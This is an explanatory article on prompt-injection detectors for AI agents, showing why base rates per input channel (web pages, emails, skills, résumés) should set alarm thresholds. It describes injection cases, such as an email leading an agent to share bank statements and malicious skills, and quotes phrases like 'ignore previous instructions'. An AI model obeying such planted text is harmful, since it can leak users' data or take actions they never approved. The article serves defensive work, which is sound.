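# Setting separate alarm thresholds for each input channel of an AI agent

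## Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf, such as opening web pages, answering email, running commands and editing files. Much of what it reads comes from neither its user nor its developer. Each kind of source it reads from is an input channel. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists file reads, web pages, shell command output and external tool responses as channels for Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. Other agents read their user's mail or install skills, which are packages of instructions and code that third parties publish on online marketplaces to give agents new abilities.

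Anyone who can write into one of these channels can attempt prompt injection, which means planting text meant to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an agent to deal with the night's emails, and one of them contains text that leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and share them with the attacker. This works because the developer's instructions and the untrusted text reach the model in a single prompt. David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current language models enforce no security boundary between the two.

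A common defence is to put a detector in front of the model. The detector scores each input for how likely it is to contain an attack, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some systems then block the input. Claude Code's detector instead adds a warning to the agent's context and then passes the text along.

A score of 0.9 can mean a 90% chance of an attack only if attacks are as common in the channel as in the examples the detector learned from. Training sets often contain about as many attacks as harmless inputs, but attacks are far rarer in real channels.

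### What an alarm is worth

An input either contains an attack or does not, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. An attack that raises an alarm is a true positive, and an attack that raises none is a false negative. A harmless input that raises an alarm is a false positive, and one that raises none is a true negative.

The detector's sensitivity is the share of attacks that raise an alarm (machine-learning papers call it recall, or the true-positive rate). Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alarm. A tester can measure both rates on labelled examples. Neither depends on how common attacks are among those examples, because each rate is calculated from only the attacks or only the harmless inputs.

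Anyone who has to act on an alarm needs to know the positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, which is the share of alarms that are real attacks. PPV depends on the two rates above and on the base rate, which is the share of inputs in the channel that contain an attack. The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is 1 minus the PPV, but the two can be very different. For example, a detector can have a false-positive rate of 1% even though 99.9% of its alarms are false.

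To see how, write π for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate, and send *N* inputs through the detector. There are π*N* attacks among them, which produce π*sN* alarms. The other (1 − π)*N* inputs are harmless and produce (1 − π)*fN* alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Bayes' rule converts the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm.

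The same rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of attacks for each harmless input. Before the detector runs, the odds are π/(1 − π). Among the inputs that raised an alarm they are π*s* to (1 − π)*f*. So

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

or, in words, the odds after an alarm equal the odds before it times *s*/*f*. That last fraction is the likelihood ratio of an alarm: how many times likelier an alarm is for an attack than for a harmless input. The odds form keeps the channel and the detector apart. The first factor on the right belongs entirely to the channel, and the second to the detector at its current threshold. It also gives a quick test of whether an alarm is more likely true than false: the likelihood ratio has to exceed the number of harmless inputs per attack.

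### One detector on three channels

In this example, a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate (a likelihood ratio of 95) runs on three channels. Attacks appear in 1 in 100,000 web pages, 1 in 10,000 emails and 1 in 50 third-party skills. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, which we round for the web figure. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills among 3,984, which we round for the skills figure. The email figure is an assumption.

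| Channel | Base rate | Attacks per million inputs | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Emails | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Skills | 1 in 50 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly everything in every channel is harmless and 1% of the harmless items is about 10,000. The rows differ mainly in how many attacks there are to find. An alarm is equally strong evidence for a skill and a web page, since it multiplies the odds of an attack by 95 in both cases. For a skill, the odds start at 1 to 49 and an alarm raises them to 95 to 49, a little under two to one in favour of an attack. For a web page, they start at 1 to 99,999 and an alarm raises them to only about 1 to 1,050, so an attack is still very unlikely.

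The detector raises no alarm for 5% of attacks and 99% of harmless inputs, so the absence of an alarm divides the odds of an attack by about 20. A skill that raises no alarm still has odds of about 1 to 970 of being an attack, slightly higher than the 1 to 1,050 for the web page that did raise one. An agent that uses one threshold for both channels and trusts whatever stays below it therefore distrusts the safer input.

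Raising sensitivity would barely reduce the share of web alarms that are false, because going from 95% to 100% lifts the likelihood ratio only from 95 to 100. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, with sensitivity held at 95%, lifts the ratio to 950, but that still leaves about 105 false alarms for every true one. For half of the web alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000, compared with 1.9% for skills.

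(The example gives the detector the same error rates on all three kinds of text. No real detector is likely to be so obliging, but holding the rates fixed shows what the base rate does by itself.)

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers studied this problem long before anyone attacked language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied Bayes' rule to programs that search a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. A longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000.

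Both versions start with a medical example. A test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher, and Axelsson admits to being surprised too. The base-rate fallacy in the titles is the habit of ignoring how rare the disease is when estimating that chance.

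Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Each day it might log 1,000,000 records and face one or two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records (an average estimated from an earlier study of break-ins). At two intrusions a day, 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

At that base rate, Bayes' rule gives a PPV of 66% for a detector that catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70% and the same false-positive rate, the PPV would be 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the PPV falls to about 2%, even for a detector that catches every intrusion. Axelsson therefore concludes that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit such a system, and that the false-positive rate has to be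 on the order of 1 in 100,000 events.

If ten log records count as one event, the installation produces 100,000 events a day, and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 false alarms. One security officer could conceivably look into that many, but Axelsson argues that the officer would stop bothering, since at most two of the alarms would be real. There were no experiments on security staff to support this, so Axelsson relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies seemed to indicate that most operators have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. On this view, the number of false alarms should be compared with the number of intrusions one expects to catch, because almost any detector looks good when its false alarms are compared with the huge number of harmless events.

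Axelsson then compared the requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. At those rates, Axelsson estimated, only between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alarms would be correct. Systems that look for anything unusual did worst as a group. A few others came close to the target, including the best system in a large US military evaluation, but that evaluation used simulated traffic, and it was unclear how well the result would hold outside the test.

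Axelsson's arithmetic still holds, but its inputs were guesses. He called the probabilities subjective and asked for measurements to replace them. The false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 follows from his assumed base rate of 2 in 100,000, so it isn't a universal standard. An installation where 1 event in 50 was an intrusion could get the same two-to-one odds that an alarm is real with a false-positive rate of 1%. Axelsson also assumed that a security officer would tire of false alarms. When Anthropic's detector flags a harmless web page, the agent sees the page with a warning attached, and no person has to read anything. A PPV of 0.1% may be tolerable there but unworkable where every alarm blocks a document or interrupts a person.

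### The same argument for prompt injection

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to prompt injection and call it "the base rate problem". They consider a detector run either by an application's developer on that application's requests or by the model's provider on all traffic. The provider's case is harder because its traffic includes an enormous volume of ordinary chat. People typing into a chatbot have little reason to attack themselves, so this chat contains hardly any attacks and lowers the base rate further. Detectors usually raise an alarm whenever "attack" is the more likely label, which treats false alarms and missed attacks as equally bad. Jacob and colleagues think this is wrong when nearly every input is harmless, and they judge detectors by the share of attacks caught at false-positive rates of 1% and below.

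Judged that way, well-known detectors look poor. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, caught 22.8% of the attacks in their benchmark at its default threshold, with a false-positive rate of 2.9%. They doubt that any provider would willingly block 3% of the harmless use of its system. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, PromptGuard caught 9.4%. The detector that Jacob and colleagues trained themselves caught 65.3% at that rate, and 94.8% at a rate of 1%. (They chose each threshold on the same data they then tested on, which they say in retrospect was a mistake, so performance in use would probably be somewhat worse.)

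A 94.8% detection rate with a 1% false-positive rate almost exactly matches the imaginary detector in the three-channel example, so that detector is not unrealistically bad. The stricter setting has a likelihood ratio of about 650, but on web pages that still means about 150 false alarms for every true one. On skills, it would raise the PPV from 66% to about 93%, but it would miss roughly 6,900 attacks in a million skills, compared with about 1,000 for the looser setting. These differences are the reason to choose the threshold by channel.

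Jacob and colleagues based their argument on attacks being rare but didn't say how rare. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) calculates detectors' precision at several attack rates. The best detector, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa, has a false-positive rate of about 1.2% on ordinary test inputs and an F1 score of 0.988 out of 1, where F1 combines precision and sensitivity. But slightly more than half of the test inputs were attacks. If 1 input in 10 were an attack, the detector's precision would be 0.893. It would be 0.431 at 1 in 100 and 0.070 at 1 in 1,000, the rate Shire and Kim regard as realistic. For a second detector, built on the smaller model DistilBERT, the corresponding figures are 0.813, 0.284 and 0.038.

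The odds form shows that the detector's likelihood ratio stays the same when the base rate changes. A precision of 0.893 is odds of about 8.3 to 1, and the odds before the alarm were 1 to 9, so the likelihood ratio is about 75. The other two precisions also give 75, and for DistilBERT all three give about 39. The precision at any base rate can therefore be calculated from the likelihood ratio, provided the error rates hold. At 1 attack in 100,000, the rate assumed for web pages, a likelihood ratio of 75 means a precision below 0.1%.

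Related work also commonly uses test sets with many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls afterwards and look for signs that an attack has succeeded. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

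Abbasi and colleagues varied the attack rate. One of their detectors, a simple statistical model, has an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session, so 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect, and the attack rate does not affect it. At the chosen threshold, the detector caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. About half the sessions in the test set were attacks, which gives a precision (the share of alerts that are real attacks) of about 80%. If only 2% of sessions are attacks, precision falls to 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% it falls to 0.4%. Precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions. At a 2% attack rate, it is 11.7% if they are all ordinary and 3.9% if they all resemble attacks.

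The skills channel in the three-channel example also has a 2% attack rate, and two in three of its alarms were real. At the same attack rate, only one in thirteen alarms from Abbasi and colleagues' detector is real. The difference comes entirely from the likelihood ratio, which is 95 for the skills detector and 4 for Abbasi and colleagues' detector.

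## Estimating how often each channel carries an attack

The three-channel example used base rates from published counts for web pages and skills, and an assumed rate for email. Anyone setting thresholds for a real agent needs a rate for every channel it reads, but published figures are of limited help because they vary so widely. For skills alone, they range from 0.16% to about 17%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how people separate one channel from another, what they count as a single input, and which texts they classify as attacks.

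### Where to divide the channels

The most useful way to group sources is by who can write to them. An attacker has to get text in front of the agent, which is far easier on a public forum than in a folder that only the user's colleagues can edit. Grouping by file format works poorly because a company handbook and a thread of reader comments may both be web pages, even though strangers can write only in the comments.

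Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections they found on the web by who had put them there:

| Who wrote the injection | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| A contributor, such as someone posting a job advert | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user commenting on a forum, blog or social network | 220 | 127 | 81 |

(A host is one named web server, roughly a site.) These are counts rather than rates, because the study doesn't say how many comment threads or job adverts the whole collection contains. But they show that "the web" includes at least three groups of writers with different access.

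Vetting and popularity also affect how often a channel carries an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk ran the same detectors on all of ClawHub, an open marketplace of skills for the agent OpenClaw, and on the 100 most-used skills listed by a second marketplace, skills.sh. Their detector for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9% of the ClawHub skills and none of the popular ones. On the web, Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and a sharp rise beyond the top 100,000.

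Each time a channel is split, there is less evidence for each of the resulting channels. If a sample contains ten attacks, the 95% range for the number expected in a sample of that size runs from about 5 to 18, so even ten attacks are only enough to estimate the base rate to within a factor of about two. At 8 attacks per million pages, finding ten takes over a million pages, and finding ten in each of twenty categories of site takes about 25 million.

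Dividing channels finely also often gains little. The odds that an alarm is a real attack scale with the base rate, so if the rates for two groups of sites differ by 20%, treating them separately changes those odds by about 20%, which is much less than the error in either rate. A split is worth making when one rate is plausibly several times the other and each part will still yield a handful of confirmed attacks. The exception is a source that outsiders can barely write to, such as the user's own files. It should have its own channel even if nobody ever finds an attack there, because pooling it with the web would almost certainly make its estimated base rate too high.

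### What to count as an input and as an attack

The 9,676 web pages with confirmed injections belong to 285 hosts, which is about 8 in a million pages and 11 in a million hosts. The two rates measure different things and are close here by coincidence. An operator can put the same injection on thousands of pages by adding one line to a server's settings, whereas a single job board may carry injections from many unrelated advertisers.

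The rate used to set a threshold has to be measured per item the detector scores, which is usually one page, one email or one skill. How far to trust that rate depends more on the number of independent attackers than on the number of items carrying an attack. In Khodayari and colleagues' full collection, one template that asks the model for a story appears on 1,463 pages but only 2 hosts. If those two operators deleted it, about an eighth of the collection's pages would drop out.

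The estimate should also count only text that reaches the model. Operators put 5,408 of the 12,075 injections in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page itself. An agent that receives only the page's text doesn't receive these injections, so its base rate is lower than the rate for pages stored with their headers. The rate also depends on which pages the agent visits. An agent that mostly visits popular sites encounters fewer injections than a crawler does, and one that searches job boards probably encounters more, since job listings had higher rates even on some popular domains.

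The definition of an attack can change the estimate far more than any of this. Khodayari and colleagues labelled their cases by apparent purpose, sometimes giving a case more than one label. The most common purpose was to make the model produce garbage, such as random numbers (8,469 cases). Others included stopping AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text (4,093), exposing bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word (3,096), and promoting a product, source or person (1,521). Only 13 cases, on 10 pages, were attempts to extract secrets or system prompts.

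Even if all ten of those pages came from the 1.2 billion addresses, the rate would be below 1 in 100 million, about a thousandth of the rate for all injections. An operator who worries only about stolen data should therefore use a much lower base rate for the same pages than one who also objects to skewed product recommendations.

A workable rule is to count as an attack anything the operator wants an alarm to stop. A site owner's "do not train on this" notice could count as an attack or as harmless. A tutorial that quotes an injection is harmless, even if it looks just like an attack. Using one definition throughout matters most. If notices to bots count as harmless in the base rate but as attacks in the set used to measure sensitivity, the PPV formula combines numbers based on different definitions of an attack.

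### Web pages

Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Running a language model over that much text would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 phrases. They built the list by collecting known attack wordings, such as "ignore previous instructions", and swapping in alternatives for the verbs and nouns. They used a standard string-matching algorithm to check for all the phrases in a single pass through each page.

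The search produced 27,860 candidates on 20,350 pages and 999 hosts. Some came from tutorials, source-code examples or news articles about prompt injection. The team grouped candidates that shared the same phrase, surroundings and position in the page. Two reviewers then judged whether the text worked as an instruction to a model or only described one. They accepted matches in HTTP headers automatically, since such phrases have no ordinary use there. That left 12,075 confirmed cases, or 43% of the candidates.

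Adding cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the collection to 15,387. Of these cases, 95% follow one of 54 templates, so a detector that recognised only those templates would catch nearly everything in the collection. In the most common template, the attacker tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. The repetition is partly a result of the team's method, because they searched for stock phrases and so were more likely to find cases that used them.

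For the same reason, 8 pages per million is a lower bound. The search would miss an injection in an uncommon language, an unfamiliar paraphrase, encoded text or text inside an image. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages behind a login, and a site can show an injection to AI agents while serving a clean page to the crawler. Khodayari and colleagues say they don't know how much they missed. The injections they found tend to last. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy.

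Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in 2026, using monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. The scan also began by searching for phrases, including "if you are an AI". Most of these matches were harmless passages from research papers, educational posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google therefore used its language model Gemini to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people then checked the results.

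The remaining cases were mostly pranks, instructions for summarising a page, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site lured agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the user's files, most of which looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that another company, Forcepoint, found more purposeful examples in the same period, including complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at any agent able to make one.

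The number of pages in Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the page counts, so this percentage doesn't give a base rate. Raising the attack rate in the web row of the three-channel example by 32% would increase the share of alarms that are real only from about 0.10% to 0.13%.

### Skill marketplaces

A skill marketplace is small enough to inspect in full, and several groups have tried. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned ClawHub, the OpenClaw marketplace, and confirmed some of the alarms by hand. *ClawdPwned* assessed skills there against a standard list of language-model security risks. Koi, a security company, audited every skill then on ClawHub and repeated the audit as the marketplace grew.

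Two larger studies went beyond ClawHub. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected skills from two community registries and ran the suspicious ones in isolated containers to see what they did. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector whose developers ran it on about 150,000 skills from seven registries and reviewed every alarm.

| Count | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
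|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update of 16 February 2026 | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | about 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

The security company Bitdefender found an even higher rate, with malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks.

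The two figures of 1.9% look like independent confirmation, but it would be a mistake to lean on them.

The 76 is a partial count, because the Snyk team did not have time to review every skill its detectors flagged. The detectors raised at least one critical alarm on 534 skills, or 13.4% of the total. *ClawdPwned* uses a different standard to classify 49 skills as "likely malicious", including one for manipulating votes on Reddit.

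Koi's much higher count comes almost entirely from one campaign. Of its 341 malicious skills, 335 used nearly identical tactics, telling the user to install a "prerequisite" that was really malware. The other six make up 0.2% of the marketplace, close to the rates in the two large multi-registry studies. One reading is that a few skills in a thousand are normally malicious, and that this campaign raised ClawHub's rate more than fiftyfold.

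Other collections are just as lopsided. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that 607 of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub used a fake prerequisite. In Liu and colleagues' set, one actor was responsible for 54% of the malicious skills. A base rate measured in such a marketplace depends mostly on whether a large campaign was running at the time.

Liu and colleagues' 0.16% is low partly because they required strong evidence. Pattern matching and a language model narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287 suspicious ones. Of those, 762 did something suspicious when run, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as attacks, all of which the registries later removed. But each run was limited to 60 seconds, and when the researchers reviewed a tenth of the unconfirmed skills, they found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. Applying that percentage to all the unconfirmed skills adds about 80 attacks and raises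 the rate to 0.24%. Another 93% of the reviewed skills contained triggers that hadn't activated within the 60 seconds. If most of those skills were attacks, the true rate would be closer to 4%.

Koc, Erichsen and colleagues had data on 67,453 ClawHub skills in *ClawHub Security Signals* but chose not to estimate prevalence. Each skill had results from three scanners and a final verdict from the marketplace's automated review, nearly always produced by a language model. The scanners flagged 7.8%, 6.6% and 48.7% of the skills. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both, and 81.9% of all flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. The automated review called 206 skills (0.3%) malicious, and about a quarter of those were not flagged by any scanner.

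Koc and colleagues argue that they can measure how often scanners disagree even if the verdicts are wrong, whereas a prevalence estimate would be only as accurate as the verdicts. That seems right, because the same data would give a base rate anywhere from 0.3% to 49%, depending on which automated label was trusted.

This uncertainty matters more for skills than for the web. An alarm from the detector in the three-channel example multiplies the odds of an attack by 95. On skills, 13% of its alarms would be real at Liu and colleagues' base rate, and 93% at Koi's first rate. On web pages, more than 99% of its alarms would be false even if the true rate were ten times the measured floor.

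### Email, résumés and code repositories

The evidence on email has counts but no totals. Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all trying to make an AI assistant remember and favour the company, but it didn't say how many emails the links came from. The prompts also run only when someone clicks the link containing them, so they differ somewhat from instructions in an email that an agent reads.

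Email defenders say attacks on email agents have been rare so far. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email-security company Sublime, call them mostly proof of concept. The hidden text they usually see is copied from newsletters or novels to make a scam look harmless to a spam filter. They say prompt injection in its familiar form accounts for "less than 1%", but don't say what that is a percentage of. Steve Wilson, quoted by ReversingLabs, had seen attackers experimenting but no evidence of routine, large-scale use.

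Microsoft (2026) also describes a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters, a trick familiar from prompt injection research, to break up words such as "funding" so that email filters wouldn't detect them. A detector that looked for such characters would have raised an alarm on all of those emails. They were malicious but contained no instructions for an AI agent, so an operator has to decide in advance whether to count such emails as attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) is a collection of email attacks that contestants wrote on request, so it can't show how often attacks occur in ordinary email. None of these sources gives attacks as a share of all emails, so the 1 in 10,000 in the three-channel example remains an assumption.

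Résumés are much better documented. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detector looked for text that human readers couldn't see, such as white letters on a white page, then used a language model to judge whether the hidden text was an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

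In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, applicants had hidden only lists of skills or invented experience, not instructions, to improve their match with the job. If only hidden instructions count as prompt injection, the rate falls to roughly 1 in 900 in hireEZ's more recent collection and 1 in 2,500 in its older one. Zhang and colleagues also found that the share of flagged résumés declined after 2024, while their estimated number kept rising because more people were applying. A threshold depends on the share, but the growing number still adds to the reviewers' workload.

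Liu and colleagues' study offers a partial figure for code repositories, since the skills they examined came from 11,246 public GitHub repositories. The 0.16% covers only skill packages. It shouldn't be applied to the issues, comments and documentation that a coding agent also reads, because strangers can write in some of those without publishing anything themselves.

### Working back from the alarm rate

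An operator who finds no published rate for a channel can try to estimate one from the detector's own alarms. The alarm rate, *a*, is the share of all inputs that raise an alarm, which is the denominator of the PPV formula:

$$a = \pi s + (1-\pi) f$$

Solving for the base rate, π, gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\pi = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

Subtracting the false-positive rate from the alarm rate removes the alarms that would appear if every input were harmless. Dividing the result by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate allows for the attacks that the detector misses. With an alarm rate of 1.2%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the estimated share of inputs that are attacks is 0.2/89, or about 0.22%.

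With an alarm rate of 0.8%, the same formula gives −0.22%, which is impossible. Either the sample happened to contain fewer false alarms than usual, or the detector raises false alarms less often on this channel than it did on the text used to test it. Replacing the negative number with zero hides the problem.

The correction is unreliable when attacks are rare because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the first example, a false-positive rate of 1.1% instead of 1.0% would halve the estimate, and 1.2% would reduce it to zero. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 40,000 inputs known to be harmless. The correction is impractical for web pages, because if 1 in 100,000 carried an attack, this detector's alarm rate would be 1.00089%, and distinguishing that from 1% would take about 500 million pages known to be harmless.

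The correction works better where attacks are common, provided the error rates were measured on the same kind of text. Snyk's figures show how much the estimate can change if they weren't. Its critical-level detectors flagged 13.4% of ClawHub skills, caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious ones and raised no alarms on the 100 popular skills from skills.sh. If we assume a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of zero, the correction gives a base rate of 14%. But popular skills may be much cleaner than ordinary ones. If the false-positive rate on ordinary ClawHub skills were 10%, the base rate would be 4%.

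### Confirming alarms by hand

The remedy is to look at the alarms. If reviewers check a random sample of them, the share that turn out to be real is a direct estimate of the PPV, and

$$\pi = \frac{a \times \text{PPV}}{s}$$

This calculation doesn't need the false-positive rate. Suppose the alarm rate is 1.2%, the sensitivity is 0.9, and reviewers find that 51 of 300 sampled alarms (17%) are real. The base rate is then 1.2% × 0.17 / 0.9, or about 0.23%. Sampling error in the review gives a range of roughly 0.17% to 0.28%, and the estimate can never be negative. If the sensitivity is unknown, leaving out the division gives a lower bound. Khodayari and colleagues calculated their lower bound this way, except that they reviewed all their candidates instead of a sample.

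Zhang and colleagues' study shows the method at work. On 62,029 résumés they compared two detectors, the one described above and another that compares an image of each page with the text a computer extracts from it. Reviewers then checked some of the results:

| Result | Résumés | Checked | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors raised an alarm | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the hidden-text detector did | 276 | 100 | 60 |
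| Only the image-comparison detector did | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither did | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Scaling up each row gives about 724 real cases among the flagged résumés, or 1.17% of the total. The hidden-text detector alone has an estimated positive predictive value (PPV) of 86.1%. The overall figure of 1%, which Zhang and colleagues call a conservative lower bound, counts every alarm from that detector, including false ones. Multiplying it by the PPV gives a safer lower bound of about 0.9%.

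### Stating a range when no attack has turned up

The last row of that table contains no attacks, and it is easy to read it as showing that the detectors missed almost nothing. A hundred résumés can't show that. If a share *p* of inputs are attacks, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of finding none is the solution of

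$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* harmless inputs and no attacks, the 95% range for the base rate runs from zero to 3/*n*.

For the unflagged résumés, the upper end is 3%, or about 1,800 missed cases out of 61,151. That is more than twice the 724 that the detectors found, so the data are consistent with a total rate anywhere from about 1.2% to 4.1%. If a check of 250 unflagged résumés had found nothing, as the check of 100 did, we could have concluded that the detectors had probably caught at least half of the cases.

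Even a loose upper limit on the base rate can be useful. Suppose a company reads 3,000 randomly chosen emails and finds no attacks. Its base rate for email is then probably below 1 in 1,000. With the detector from the three-channel example, at most about 9% of email alarms would be real, which is enough to rule out automatically deleting every flagged email. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 emails with no attacks among them.

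The rule assumes that attacks arrive independently, but the skills data show that this assumption can fail badly. A sample taken just before Koi's 335-skill campaign began could have contained no attacks and still been a poor guide to the following week. Inputs that share a source may not be independent either. If 20,000 harmless emails came from 200 senders, they are closer to 200 observations than to 20,000 for predicting whether the next new sender will be an attacker. The upper limit on the share of malicious senders is then 3/200, or 1.5%, rather than 3/20,000.

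## Measuring the detector's errors on each channel's own text

The three-channel example gave the detector the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on every kind of text, but real detectors' error rates vary widely from one kind to another. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026; not the Liu who led the skills study) found that ProtectAI v2, a popular open detector, raises false alarms on 0.5% of ordinary web pages, 1.2% of business emails and 66.9% of the records returned by a simulated shop and airline. Even if the detector caught every attack, an alarm would multiply the odds of an attack by 200 on the web pages and by only 1.5 on the records. An operator who knew both base rates exactly but had tested the detector only on web pages would still get the threshold for the records badly wrong.

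### The spectrum effect in medicine

A medical test's sensitivity and specificity (1 minus the false-positive rate) stay the same as long as only the proportion of sick people changes. Medical students usually learn that these rates are fixed properties of the test, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat them as "inherently stable".

A new population usually includes different kinds of sick and healthy people. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein first observed in 1978 that sensitivity and specificity could differ between groups of patients. Researchers now call this the spectrum effect. According to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, it usually occurs because sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is, and specificity depends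 on what other conditions people without it have.

*Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) looked for the effect in 23 published meta-analyses. In 8 of them, sensitivity or specificity changed significantly with prevalence. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes how this can happen. If doctors develop a test on patients they already suspect of having a disease, then use it to screen the general public, its specificity will typically rise and its sensitivity fall.

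For prompt injection, a security tutorial that quotes an attack is like a healthy patient with suspicious symptoms, and an attack worded as an ordinary request is like a mild case. The comparison is limited because many of the false alarms Liu found were on text that doesn't resemble an attack. An operator therefore can't predict a channel's false-positive rate by guessing how many texts in it resemble attacks.

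### Replaying tool calls to get harmless text

Measuring a false-positive rate requires text known to be harmless. Liu got it from two agent benchmarks: AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both benchmarks include the tool calls that solve each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and without any attack in the simulated data, and recorded 339 tool outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench.

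For the attacks, Liu planted text in the simulated data, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as an attack if it differed from the clean one. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the planted text, but AgentDojo re-wraps long passages when it formats them, so the search labelled every output containing one of the attacks as harmless. Correct flags on those outputs would then have counted as false alarms.

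Liu tested fifteen detectors this way, and also on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks planted in emails, tables and programming answers. The table shows seven of the detectors. The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold, while the detection columns use whatever threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate on that benchmark.

| Detector | False alarms: ordinary text | False alarms: AgentDojo | False alarms: τ-bench | Attacks caught: BIPIA | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: τ-bench |
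|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
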